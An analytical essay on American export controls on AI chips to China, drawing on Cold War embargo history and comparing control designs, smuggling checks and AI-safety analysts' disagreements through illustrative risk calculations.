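American officials expected the Soviet Union to get computers eventually. According to Phenomenal World's review of a book by Daniels and Krige, Cold War controls aimed for *lead time*, meaning that the United States should have something better by the time its rival had today's technology. Krige and Daniels write that from the 1970s officials wanted a gap of at least one generation. In 1976 an influential Pentagon report, by a panel under the Texas Instruments executive Fred Bucy, recommended concentrating controls on know-how and manufacturing equipment instead of finished goods. Krige and Daniels think the 2022 controls go further because they try to make the gap as wide as possible.

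An embargo of this kind meets its own goal if it delays the rival, however the leader uses the extra time. The United States used much of its Cold War lead in electronics to build more accurate missiles and to track Soviet submarines. That record offers little encouragement to those who hope that American AI laboratories will use a lead to be more cautious.

### Did the lag make nuclear war less likely?

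In one case Soviet weakness clearly helped to produce an agreement. According to War on the Rocks, American intelligence judged in 1970 that Moscow wanted limits on missile defence largely out of "fear that U.S. technology could put it ahead". The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 imposed such limits on both countries. Supporters of the chip controls hope for this kind of leverage.

But a technological lead could also make a first strike more tempting, or make the weaker side fear one. In 1961 Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that a nuclear balance is stable when each side can survive an attack and still retaliate. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes how American technology undermined this condition. In 1970 the United States began putting several separately aimed warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union followed in 1974 but struggled to make its warheads accurate. By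 1980 it had 75% of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, mostly in fixed silos, compared with 24% for the United States. An accurate American attack could therefore destroy a much larger share of the Soviet arsenal than a Soviet attack could destroy of the American one.

Soviet leaders noticed that their country was falling behind. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had access to secret reports, describes a KGB computer model that compared the two countries' strength using about 40,000 weighted factors. The model fixed American power at 100. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union was safe from attack at 60, but by 1984 its score was 45. Below 40, the KGB would have told the leadership that it could no longer guarantee the country's security. Advisers had also persuaded Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB and then the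 country, that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind in economic power and science.

Before 1980, Soviet missile submarines on duty had to be ready to fire within four hours. By the mid-1980s, the navy had cut this to 20 minutes. In November 1983, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons.

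American intelligence told the president in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of war. The advisory board later rejected that judgement, and a study by the CIA (1997) also found that the Soviet fear of war was mostly real. Others have dismissed the episode as propaganda. The board was unsure how far the KGB model influenced the Politburo, and found no sign that war plans depended on it.

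Even if the fear was real, export controls were at most a small part of its cause. Soviet leaders were worried about American rearmament, the new Pershing II missiles in Europe, and their own economy. The Soviet Union would have been behind in computing even without the controls. In September 1983 Soviet satellites falsely reported an American launch, and better computers might have made the warning systems more reliable, but the Americans had false alarms in 1979 and 1980 with much better computers.

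The Toshiba machines show how a country could lose relative power and still become safer. Soviet commanders had learned from spies in the US Navy that the Americans were good at tracking Soviet submarines. Quieter submarines weakened the American position, but by Schelling and Halperin's reasoning they also made Moscow more confident that it could retaliate, and so less likely to fire on a false warning. The gain in safety is uncertain, because quiet Soviet submarines could also get closer to American ones.

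The American lead in technology helped shape the treaty that ended this phase of the arms race. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that START I, signed in 1991, cut the Soviet weapons that Washington feared most while leaving American high-technology weapons relatively unrestricted. This is some evidence that the lead gave Washington leverage, but Moscow signed after its alliance had dissolved and while its economy was failing.

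### Buyers that built their own

Three other cases are better known as warnings that a refusal creates a competitor. The delays below are rough judgements.

| Buyer | What Washington refused | Likely delay from the refusal | New rival supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Supercomputers for weapons work, mid-1960s | Small | A weak one |
| India | A supercomputer, late 1980s | Three or four years | A minor one |
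| China | Satellites and satellite parts, from 1999 | About six years in commercial launches | Yes, and European companies gained too |

**France.** France belonged to CoCom, but the United States did not want to help it build nuclear weapons, and in the mid-1960s refused to let the French weapons programme buy the most powerful American computers, including Control Data's 6600. In 1966 President de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul to create a national computer industry, partly because of this refusal and partly because General Electric had just taken control of Bull, the leading French computer company. France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. Its scientists had found a workable design only the year before, so a lack of computers was probably not their main problem. The company created by the plan never seriously challenged IBM, and in 1976 it merged with a partly American-owned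 firm.

**India.** The United States sold India a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, with restrictions on its use, but refused to sell one for the Indian Institute of Science. In 1988 the Indian government set up a centre to build its own supercomputers. The centre completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991 and sold a few abroad. The machine linked many British-made processors, which the centre could buy freely, and its 1998 successor used American ones. India had learned to design supercomputers, but not to make the chips inside them. Such bans are generally hard to sustain because, as the National Academies' *High-Performance Computing* notes, the most advanced technology reaches ordinary machines within a few years.

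**China.** In the 1990s American companies helped China investigate failed launches of their satellites, and Congress feared that the advice had improved Chinese missiles. From March 1999 it put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. China could no longer launch satellites with American parts, and it lost most of its foreign launch business. A French manufacturer then designed satellites without restricted American parts, and China launched the first in 2005. China also exported complete communications satellites, starting with one for Nigeria in 2007.

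American companies' share of world satellite-making revenue fell from over 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% in the mid-2000s. The new rules were only one reason. The telecoms boom had also collapsed, and European competitors were improving. Congress let the government relax the rules from 2013, but not for China. By then China had put people into orbit and was building its own satellite navigation system. It had begun both projects before 1999, much as it began subsidising chip factories long before the current chip controls.

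The embargoes probably caused some delay in all four cases, including the Soviet Union. Only China became a major supplier, and it was already trying to become one. European companies gained most quickly from the satellite rules, so American chipmakers have reason to worry about competitors in allied countries as well as in China.

### The cases nobody writes about

Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and famous cases are a biased sample. Governments publicize the supercomputers they build after being refused one, and historians write about them, but there is usually nothing to report when a country gives up or waits.

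This can badly distort estimates of how often denial backfires. Suppose governments refuse 100 requests, and 80 buyers do without the technology while 20 build their own. If historians hear of 10% of the buyers who did without and 90% of those who built their own, they will know of 8 successes and 18 failures. Denial will seem to have backfired in 69% of cases, when the true figure is 20%. These numbers are invented, but the historical record does have this bias. Other biases make denial look more effective than it was, since officials can claim success with countries that never much wanted the technology, and the best smugglers leave no evidence.

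There is even less evidence on whether the embargoes made catastrophe more or less likely. Historians have mostly measured their effects on sales, military strength and years of technological lag. The French, Indian and Chinese cases provide almost no evidence about catastrophic risk. The Soviet case provides some, but part of it suggests that the embargo raised the risk and part suggests that it lowered it. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, so historians have only near misses to study, and they cannot identify a war that an embargo may have prevented.

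## Does the answer depend on how the controls are designed?

American officials today, like the Bucy panel in 1976, have to decide which parts of a technology to restrict. They can restrict chips, the machines that make them, or the rental of chips abroad. They can also let China buy weaker chips, or allow sales only with continued checks on where the chips are. The choice affects how soon Chinese developers lose computing power and how hard China works to replace it.

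### Chips and the machines that make them

A ban on chips works within a year or so, because AI developers keep needing new ones, but it also sends customers to Huawei. Controls on chipmaking machines don't reduce Chinese developers' chip supply at first, but they limit how many chips Huawei can make for those customers. Selling the wrong machine is also a longer-lasting mistake than selling the wrong chip, because a lithography machine can print chips for twenty years, while an H200 sold today will be far behind the best chips by 2030.

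Banning chip sales while freely selling chipmaking machines would encourage indigenisation the most, because Chinese factories would have guaranteed customers and nothing to stop them from expanding. Selling chips and withholding machines would do the opposite, giving Chinese companies less reason to buy from Huawei while keeping Huawei small. Since 2022 Washington has mostly restricted both, but with gaps. For example, Chinese factories still buy older machines from foreign suppliers. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would tighten the rules on such sales, as Rocco explains in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

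### The case for selling weaker chips

Nvidia and some American officials want to sell China chips that are good but not the best. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argues that continued sales would keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology.

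The argument depends on software as much as on chips. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and moving a large model to Huawei's chips means rewriting and debugging a lot of code. If Chinese developers can buy a decent Nvidia chip, few will bother to switch. Huawei then earns less and hears about faults from fewer users, and the US government keeps a supply that it can threaten to cut off. For this to work, the chip on sale has to be better than Huawei's but weak enough to leave American developers well ahead.

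The H200, which President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China, does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20, the chip previously on offer, and about twice as fast as Huawei's 2026 design. Opponents thought Nvidia could have won Chinese customers with a much slower chip. They expected China to buy H200s while its own chips were scarce and to keep funding its own chip factories, so the United States would give up part of its lead without making China dependent on American chips. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

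Opponents also feared military use, with some reason. In October 2026, a Chinese university with close ties to the armed forces bought H200s despite being on an American blacklist, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026).

### What China did with the offer

Beijing limited H200 sales more than Washington did. In July it was considering a total of 200,000 chips, less than half of what Chinese companies had requested (Zafar, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, 2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and regulators had told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) puts the number waiting there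 in November at about 600,000. Hong Kong doesn't have enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

Those 600,000 chips have about two thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026. Beijing was keeping them out while its own AI companies were short of chips, which is strong evidence that it won't accept dependence. The stockpile is also awkward for Washington, because the chips have already left its control and Beijing can let them in whenever it likes.

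Chinese companies were much keener. In October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had on order more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a weaker card that complies with the export rules. Those orders were worth over $35 billion at list price (BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). All Chinese orders totalled more than six million cards, twice the most that Nvidia expects to make for the whole world in 2027 (杨, *传字节、阿里、腾讯订购超300万张英伟达GPU，总价逾350亿美元*, 2026). These orders exaggerate demand, because Nvidia had warned that it might supply only 5% to 10% of them, and buyers who expect rationing ask for more than they need. But black-market prices also suggest strong demand. AsiaOne reports that the price of an H200 server in mainland China had tripled in a year.

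The H20 provided a longer test of the policy. Developers stayed with Nvidia while they could buy the H20, but the sales didn't stop Huawei from making AI chips, as it was getting dies from TSMC at the time.

The dependence argument therefore describes Chinese companies quite well but the Chinese government poorly. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, conceded something similar within days of the H200 announcement, when he told Bloomberg that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. Nobody has tested how several million H200s would have affected Huawei, but the effect in 2026 would probably have been small, because Huawei could sell every chip it made.

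### Renting under supervision

*Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes refusing to sell China chips but letting Chinese companies rent them widely, with monitoring for dangerous work. The main attraction is that the owner keeps the chips. By ChinaTalk's count, rented chips supply about 36% of Chinese developers' computing power, and their owners could switch all of it off within days. Stopping sales works much more slowly, because China keeps the chips it has already bought.

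A cloud company knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which is enough to notice a large training run. It would be much harder for the company to tell what the customer was training a model to do, especially if the customer encrypted its data. Monitoring by cloud companies would therefore work better for enforcing a limit on the size of training runs than a ban on particular dangerous abilities. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* recommends combining checks on cloud customers with limits on training compute and model queries, because evading all three is harder than evading one.

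Chinese developers already rent chips on a large scale, so they do not object to renting itself. They are more likely to object to supervision, because their unreleased models would sit on computers belonging to a foreign company that was watching for trouble. This would bother developers that have started to withhold their weights more than those that publish them. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* itself predicts that the Chinese state or Chinese companies will find the arrangement condescending.

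Beijing might object to the rentals less than one would expect. It told companies to keep most of their licensed H200s off the mainland, which suggests that it minds foreign chips less when they don't displace Chinese ones at home. But Washington could end the rentals at any moment. That power makes the proposal attractive to Americans, and it also gives China a reason to keep building chip factories. No American government has made such an offer, so any prediction of China's response is guesswork.

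Under the November 2026 rule, whether a data centre needs a licence depends on where its customers have their headquarters and how much computing power they get, regardless of what they use it for. The rule does not ban renting or require supervision, but BIS could make monitoring a condition of each licence, which would provide a legal way to carry out the proposal. If BIS refuses nearly every application, the proposal cannot work. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

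The rule's threshold of about 760 H200s, counted across linked data centres, leaves little room for unlicensed frontier training, because that many chips would need almost ten years to match what 30,000 H100s do in three months. Nvidia has also reportedly set a cruder limit, telling foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This reduces how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers but doesn't reveal what those customers do with it.

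Congress doesn't seem inclined to allow more. At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, called Chinese use of American chips in Southeast Asia "unacceptable" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Checking where the chips are

Huang told the same hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. *Location verification* is meant to show when that happens. In the most discussed method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server can't exceed

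*d* = *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a server there in less than about 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow a reply down but can't speed it up, and so can make a chip look further away than it is but not nearer.

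Smugglers could still extract the key and use it to respond from another machine, or keep the chip offline. A chip might also fail to respond because of a broken cable, so inspectors would have to follow up. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that this method, backed by physical inspections, is the best available. CSET expects it to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price, but thinks people have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. It recommends that an independent body run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. The Megaspeed case involved such a conflict, because officials relied on Nvidia to count its own customer's chips.

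Location checks help to enforce a ban on a place, but they do much less to enforce a ban on a user because they can't show who is using a chip. A chip in Johor would pass the check even if a Beijing company was renting it. A chip licensed for a company in Beijing would also pass if a military laboratory across town was using it.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for every covered chip that goes abroad, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted it (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department would also have to make companies report to BIS when the mechanism failed to confirm whether a chip had been diverted. It would have a year after enactment to impose both requirements, up from 180 days in an earlier version.

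The department could accept periodic inspections or company statements instead of signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that smugglers can prepare for an inspection they know is coming. Company statements would be weaker still, because companies can deny smuggling, as Megaspeed does. The department would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and two more to require them, if it chose to. If the law were passed this month, those mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030, when foreign control over China's chip supply may already be weakening.

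Opponents question whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had said privately, though not in writing, that they could do it.

In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law. In July it was due to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Scott backed the chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), and Rehman expected the final text that month. One clause would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every advanced chip exported. Rehman would require the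 department to do so, because the records could later help inspectors verify a treaty.

### The cost of changing course

Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again, opened sales of the H200 and then restricted chip rentals. A Chinese company deciding whether to prepare for Huawei's chips has to consider future cut-offs as well as today's rules. Suppose preparing would cost it 2 and being cut off unprepared would cost it 10. It should prepare if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 20%. One sudden ban can push its estimate past that level, and a later licence won't necessarily bring it back down. An on-and-off ban may therefore push Chinese companies towards domestic chips nearly as much as a permanent one would.

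Export controls that are repeatedly lifted and reimposed deny China much less computing power than steady ones, because buyers stock up while they can. Chinese companies did this with foreign memory before December 2024 and with rented chips in November 2026. If sales are open half the time and customers buy twice as much during those periods, the ban delays purchases but doesn't reduce them. A Chatham House commentary describes American policy as "the worst of both worlds", with the president loosening controls while Congress tries to tighten them. It warns that suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan can't plan around such a policy, and controls on chipmaking machines depend on some of those suppliers.

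Reversals also make it harder to offer China chips in return for limits on AI. Suppose access is worth 1 a year to Beijing, so that a reliable ten-year deal would be worth 10. If Beijing expects a 50% chance that Washington will cancel after each year, the deal is worth only about 2. Beijing has reason to doubt that a deal would last. The H200 offer followed a trade summit, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and could end with the next trade dispute. Strict limits are also popular in America, where a survey published on 3 December found 57% in favour of strictly limiting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% against, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

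Congress could make policy steadier. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as first introduced in the House, would let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales. That would make it harder for a president to trade chip access for soybean purchases, but also for a safety agreement. An offer that Congress had approved would be more believable, though, than a BIS rule that the next administration could rewrite.

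Some changes to the limits are unavoidable because chips improve, but officials could announce a formula for them in advance. For example, they could allow sales only of chips no better than those China already makes in quantity. That rule would exclude the H200 today, and the limit would rise as Huawei's chips improved, without officials having to reverse a decision.

### The designs compared

The first three rows compare a restriction with no restriction of that kind, and the last three compare allowing a form of access with refusing it. Entries marked "Evidence" are supported by events since 2022, sometimes weakly. Entries marked "Argument" rest on reasoning or forecasts. Every entry about racing is marked "Argument" because nobody has measured how any of these designs affects developers' caution.

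| Design | American lead | Racing | Trust | Indigenisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on strong chips | Longer by weeks to months (evidence) | Calmer only if the lead grows by more than hostility does (argument) | Lower, since Beijing raises it in AI talks (evidence) | Faster, as customers move to Huawei (evidence) |
| Ban on chipmaking machines | Little gain at first, more later (evidence) | Less sudden pressure on Beijing (argument) | Lower (argument) | Fewer Chinese chips now, more work on Chinese machines (evidence) |
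| Limits on renting | Longer from 2027 (argument) | Could alarm Beijing by working quickly (argument) | Beijing protested but kept talking (evidence) | Faster, though factories can't fill the gap soon (argument) |
| Sale of weaker chips | Shorter if Beijing lets many in (argument) | Calmer if Beijing expects sales to last (argument) | Little gain so far (evidence) | Little change, since Beijing protected Huawei anyway (evidence) |
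| Sales with location checks | Shorter, but with less smuggling (argument) | Little effect (argument) | Chinese officials suspect back doors (evidence) | Faster if buyers share that suspicion (argument) |
| Supervised renting | Shorter, but Washington can end access (argument) | Calmer while access lasts (argument) | Higher than under a ban, but fragile (argument) | Slower unless Beijing expects a cut-off (argument) |

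## On which questions do safety-minded analysts split?

People who take AI catastrophe seriously disagree about the chip controls. Some want them much tighter, some would keep only part of them, and others think they do more harm than good. Several who have written at length about slowing AI down don't say whether the controls help.

### Who wants what

The Institute for Progress wants tighter controls on both chips and chipmaking machines. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues put the American lead at about eight months and think it could grow to more than two years. They estimate that American companies have about 10 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and expect stricter rules to raise this to well over 100 times and add several months to the lead. This is consistent with the lag formula, by which a tenfold wider gap adds about seven and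 a half months if training efficiency rises tenfold a year, as they think it may, and hardware grows fourfold a year. They cite an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add roughly another seven months. Chip controls would therefore supply only part of the longer lead they hope for. They concede that this lead would be fragile, because a rival could steal the best model's weights, and they want Washington to keep talking to Beijing about AI risks in the meantime.

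Dario Amodei of Anthropic told ChinaTalk in 2025 that controls were probably the best way to stay ahead of China while still being careful, though the effort "may be futile". He suggested that American developers with a two-year lead might spend six months making sure their systems were safe. He thought no argument about the danger was yet strong enough to make two rival superpowers pause. By autumn 2026 he was calling for a slower pace and still wanted the controls.

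The writer Scott Alexander thinks chip policy matters far more to the American lead than safety rules do. According to the summary in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a friendly reply, safety rules would add 1% or 2% to training costs, while chip exports could cut the American advantage in computing power from 30 times to 1.7 times. By the lag formula, a 2% handicap would shorten the lead by two to four days, and the fall from 30 to 1.7 would shorten it by 11 to 19 months. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander estimates that safety testing might cost $25 million, a thousandth of the price of a $25 billion training run. He therefore finds it inconsistent to oppose safety rules for fear of China while supporting chip sales to China.

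In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, Zvi (2025), a blogger who worries about AI catastrophe, argued that a government that puts winning the AI race first should at least try to win it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo called this reasoning "bizarre" and an example of a common mistake in the AI safety community. Zvi's argument applies only to a government that has already decided to race, and leaves open whether it should.

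Other analysts would keep some controls and drop others. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* favours renting out chips under supervision over selling them. CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023) called the original ban too blunt because it also hit harmless commercial buyers and could weaken the American chip industry's dominance, and that dominance is what makes chips useful for governing AI.

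Supporters of tight controls disagree about chip rental too. In 2025 Amodei was less worried about rental than about sales, though he thought Washington would eventually have to stop large-scale rental. Fist and colleagues count rental among the gaps in the controls that should be closed now. They report that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on top Nvidia chips rented in Thailand.

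Paul Triolo, an outright critic of the controls, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the American approach risks a conflict with China and has delayed work on an international framework for AI safety. *Against racing to AGI* comes close to the same position. It argues that racing is in nobody's interest, and it treats slowing a competitor's frontier AI as one of a racing country's two main priorities. But its definition of racing depends on motive, so a government that restricted chips mainly to keep dangerous models from criminals would not be racing.

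Some advocates of a pause want Washington to ease the controls to win Chinese trust, while others would keep them as leverage until a treaty is signed. Another proposal is to offer China a joint framework first and impose controls only if it refuses, as governments impose sanctions in response to a particular act.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) takes no side on the present controls. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, wants governments to be able to slow AI down and lists export controls among the tools that "could play a role". Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh in 2022, also left the net effect on existential risk open.

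### One sum for every route

These verdicts are easier to compare if all the routes from chips to catastrophe go into one sum:

risk = P(deal) × risk under a deal + P(no deal) × risk in a race + added risk from war

A "deal" here means an agreement between the United States and China that actually limits dangerous AI development. The risk in a race covers misuse and loss of control without such an agreement. The figures below are illustrative.

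| | Chance of a deal | Risk under a deal | Risk in a race | Added risk from war | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 20% | 5% | 20% | 2% | 19% |
| Controls, supporter's figures | 25% | 5% | 15% | 2% | 14.5% |
| Controls, critic's figures | 10% | 5% | 18% | 3% | 19.7% |

The supporter expects that leverage will make a deal slightly more likely and that a longer lead will make the race safer. The critic agrees that the lead helps a little, but expects resentment to halve the chance of a deal and increase the risk of war.

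The next table swaps one input at a time between the two. The controls lower risk whenever the total is below 19%.

| Input swapped | Supporter's total, with the critic's input | Critic's total, with the supporter's input |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | 16% | 17.8% |
| Risk in a race | 16.8% | 17% |
| Added risk from war | 15.5% | 18.7% |

Replacing any one of the critic's inputs with the supporter's reverses the critic's conclusion, but no single input from the critic reverses the supporter's. This is little evidence of who is right, because the critic's total was so close to 19%. A harsher critic might think the controls do nothing to make the race safer and leave that risk at 20%. The total would then be 21.5%, and only the supporter's figure for the race would bring it below 19%.

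The risk in a race matters most here because a deal is unlikely even without controls. If the chance of a deal without controls is only 20%, eliminating it adds 3 points of risk, and the supporter expects a safer race to reduce risk by more than that. If that chance were 60%, total risk without controls would be 13%, and controls that cut the risk in a race to 15% would still do net harm if they pushed the chance of a deal below 40%. This may explain much of the division over trust, since people who expect no deal see little to lose by offending Beijing.

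### Winning the race or using the lead

Carlsmith argues that the contest to build superintelligence need not be a prisoner's dilemma. In the essay's example, a government sees a 50% chance of extinction if it rushes and gets there first, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may easily outweigh the benefit of winning. It can therefore be stable for both sides to race or for both to wait, and a government that assumes its rival will race may cause it to do so.

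Under the same figures, total risk is 43.6% if there is a 20% chance that both sides hold back and, when they don't, an 80% chance that the United States develops advanced AI first. If controls raise that 80% to 95% and change nothing else, the reduction in risk is so small that a fall in the chance of mutual restraint from 20% to 17% would cancel it. If American developers also use their longer lead to cut their own risk from 50% to 45%, the chance of mutual restraint could fall to 6% before the controls raised total risk.

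On these numbers, whether American developers use a lead to be careful matters much more than whether they win. Winning alone would justify much damage to the chances of an agreement only if American developers were much safer than Chinese ones.

### Six disagreements

Most of the dispute over the inputs concerns six questions. The table lists positions analysts have stated, and some analysts appear on both sides. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

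| Question | Positions that favour the controls | Positions that count against them |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will transformative AI arrive? | Amodei: the critical years are 2026 to 2030 | Brookings: progress has levelled off |
| Are American developers safer? | Amodei: if the countries are level, Chinese systems may be unsafe | Fist and colleagues: Chinese companies may face the same risks as American ones |
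| Do leads produce caution? | Amodei: developers could spend part of a lead on safety. Fist and colleagues: a lead buys time to manage risks | Rendall and colleagues: Washington has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend |
| Does leverage outweigh resentment? | Fist and colleagues: a longer lead means more leverage | Triolo: American policy has impeded a safety framework |
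| How long will the chokepoint last? | Amodei: China needs 10 to 15 years to catch up in chips | CNAS: broad bans wear it away. Carlsmith: better algorithms weaken limits on compute |
| How bad would a world led by either power be? | Amodei: authoritarian countries would not use powerful AI well | Rendall and colleagues: an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home |

Few of these analysts argue directly that American developers are safer, although much of the case for the controls depends on that claim. Fist and colleagues support the controls without relying on it. They expect dangerous AI abilities to reach China eventually, and think both governments would then have reason to cooperate.

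Beijing's attitude to a deal may depend on evidence of catastrophic risk as well as on leverage or resentment. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slower pace as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this reaction partly to fierce opposition to American containment. He expects that Beijing's attitude could change if Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, chip policy would affect the chance of a deal less than either supporters or critics of the controls assume.

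### How timelines change the answer

The time left before transformative AI affects almost every other input to this debate, because the costs and benefits of the controls come at different times. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that the case against selling H200s depends on superintelligence being close, and that progress had reached a plateau. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic contradicts the second claim, but the first is still reasonable. Amodei's reasoning is similar, but he starts from a shorter timeline. He concedes that China will probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but calls that span "almost irrelevant" because he expects the decisive period to end by 2030.

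The table below shows the calculation for three arrival dates. In each pair, the first figure is without controls and the second is with them. Risk under a deal stays at 5%.

| Transformative AI arrives | Chance of a deal | Risk in a race | Added risk from war | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 10%, 10% | 20%, 16% | 1%, 1.5% | 19.5%, 16.4% |
| Around 2031 | 20%, 15% | 20%, 17% | 2%, 3% | 19%, 18.2% |
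| After 2036 | 40%, 30% | 20%, 20% | 4%, 5% | 18%, 20.5% |

If the date is early, there is hardly time to negotiate a deal anyway, and Chinese factories can't yet replace foreign chips. If it is late, China makes its own chips and the longer American lead is gone, but some of the distrust remains. The bottom row depends on the assumption that distrust lasts. If it faded within ten years, the controls would make no difference to the total by then.

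Better algorithms also limit how long any restriction on chips can work. Carlsmith calculates that if the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. At the newer estimate of a sixfold improvement each year, catching up would take about 15 months. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a real pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments, and thinks a broad coalition could hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years.

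Some advocates of an immediate pause draw the opposite conclusion from short timelines. If superintelligence is close and nobody can control it, they argue, a few months' lead is of little use and the two governments need to trust each other now. This makes sense if the risk in a race is very high and a lead barely reduces it. If the risk in a race is 80%, each percentage-point drop in the chance of a deal adds 0.75 points of risk, compared with 0.15 points if the risk in a race is 20%. Two people who both expect transformative AI by 2028 could therefore want opposite policies because only one of them expects careful developers to succeed.

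### Disagreements of fact and of value

Evidence could in principle settle the first five questions in the table of disagreements. If American developers slowed down as their lead grew, that would support Amodei's view of what a lead is for. If Beijing offered limits on AI in return for chips, that would show that the controls provide leverage. A working Chinese EUV machine would shorten everyone's estimate of how long the chokepoint will last. However, some of this evidence may arrive only after governments have had to decide. One discovery could also change several judgments at once. Proof of a secret Chinese state project, for example, would make the race look more dangerous and a deal less likely.

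How much a delay is worth depends on values as well as evidence. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, someone who cares only about people alive today should accept a six-month delay that cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should accept one that cuts it by more than about 0.05 points. The second person would therefore put more value on a lead that developers use to take precautions.

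The largest disagreement about values is over who ends up in charge. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a moral case for racing, unlike one based on national interest, works only if the world would be much better off with one's own country winning. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety too often ignore the danger of permanent authoritarian rule, but also worries about any plan to restrain AI through the military dominance of one country or coalition, even a democratic one.

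These views can change the answer. Suppose the sums above leave out futures in which people keep control of AI but one government permanently dominates the world. Suppose also that the controls cut Beijing's chance of such dominance from 10% to 5% and raise Washington's from 20% to 30%. Someone who considers Beijing's dominance as bad as any other catastrophe, and Washington's harmless, would add 5 points to the controls' benefit, enough to reverse the critic's verdict. Someone who considers either government's dominance half as bad as a catastrophe would add 2.5 points to the controls' harm, enough to reverse the result for 2031.

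People choose such weights partly by making factual predictions about how each government would behave. For the United States, they must predict whether courts, elections and a free press would still restrain a president who controlled AI far ahead of anyone else's. Rendall and colleagues doubt that people should take such restraint for granted.
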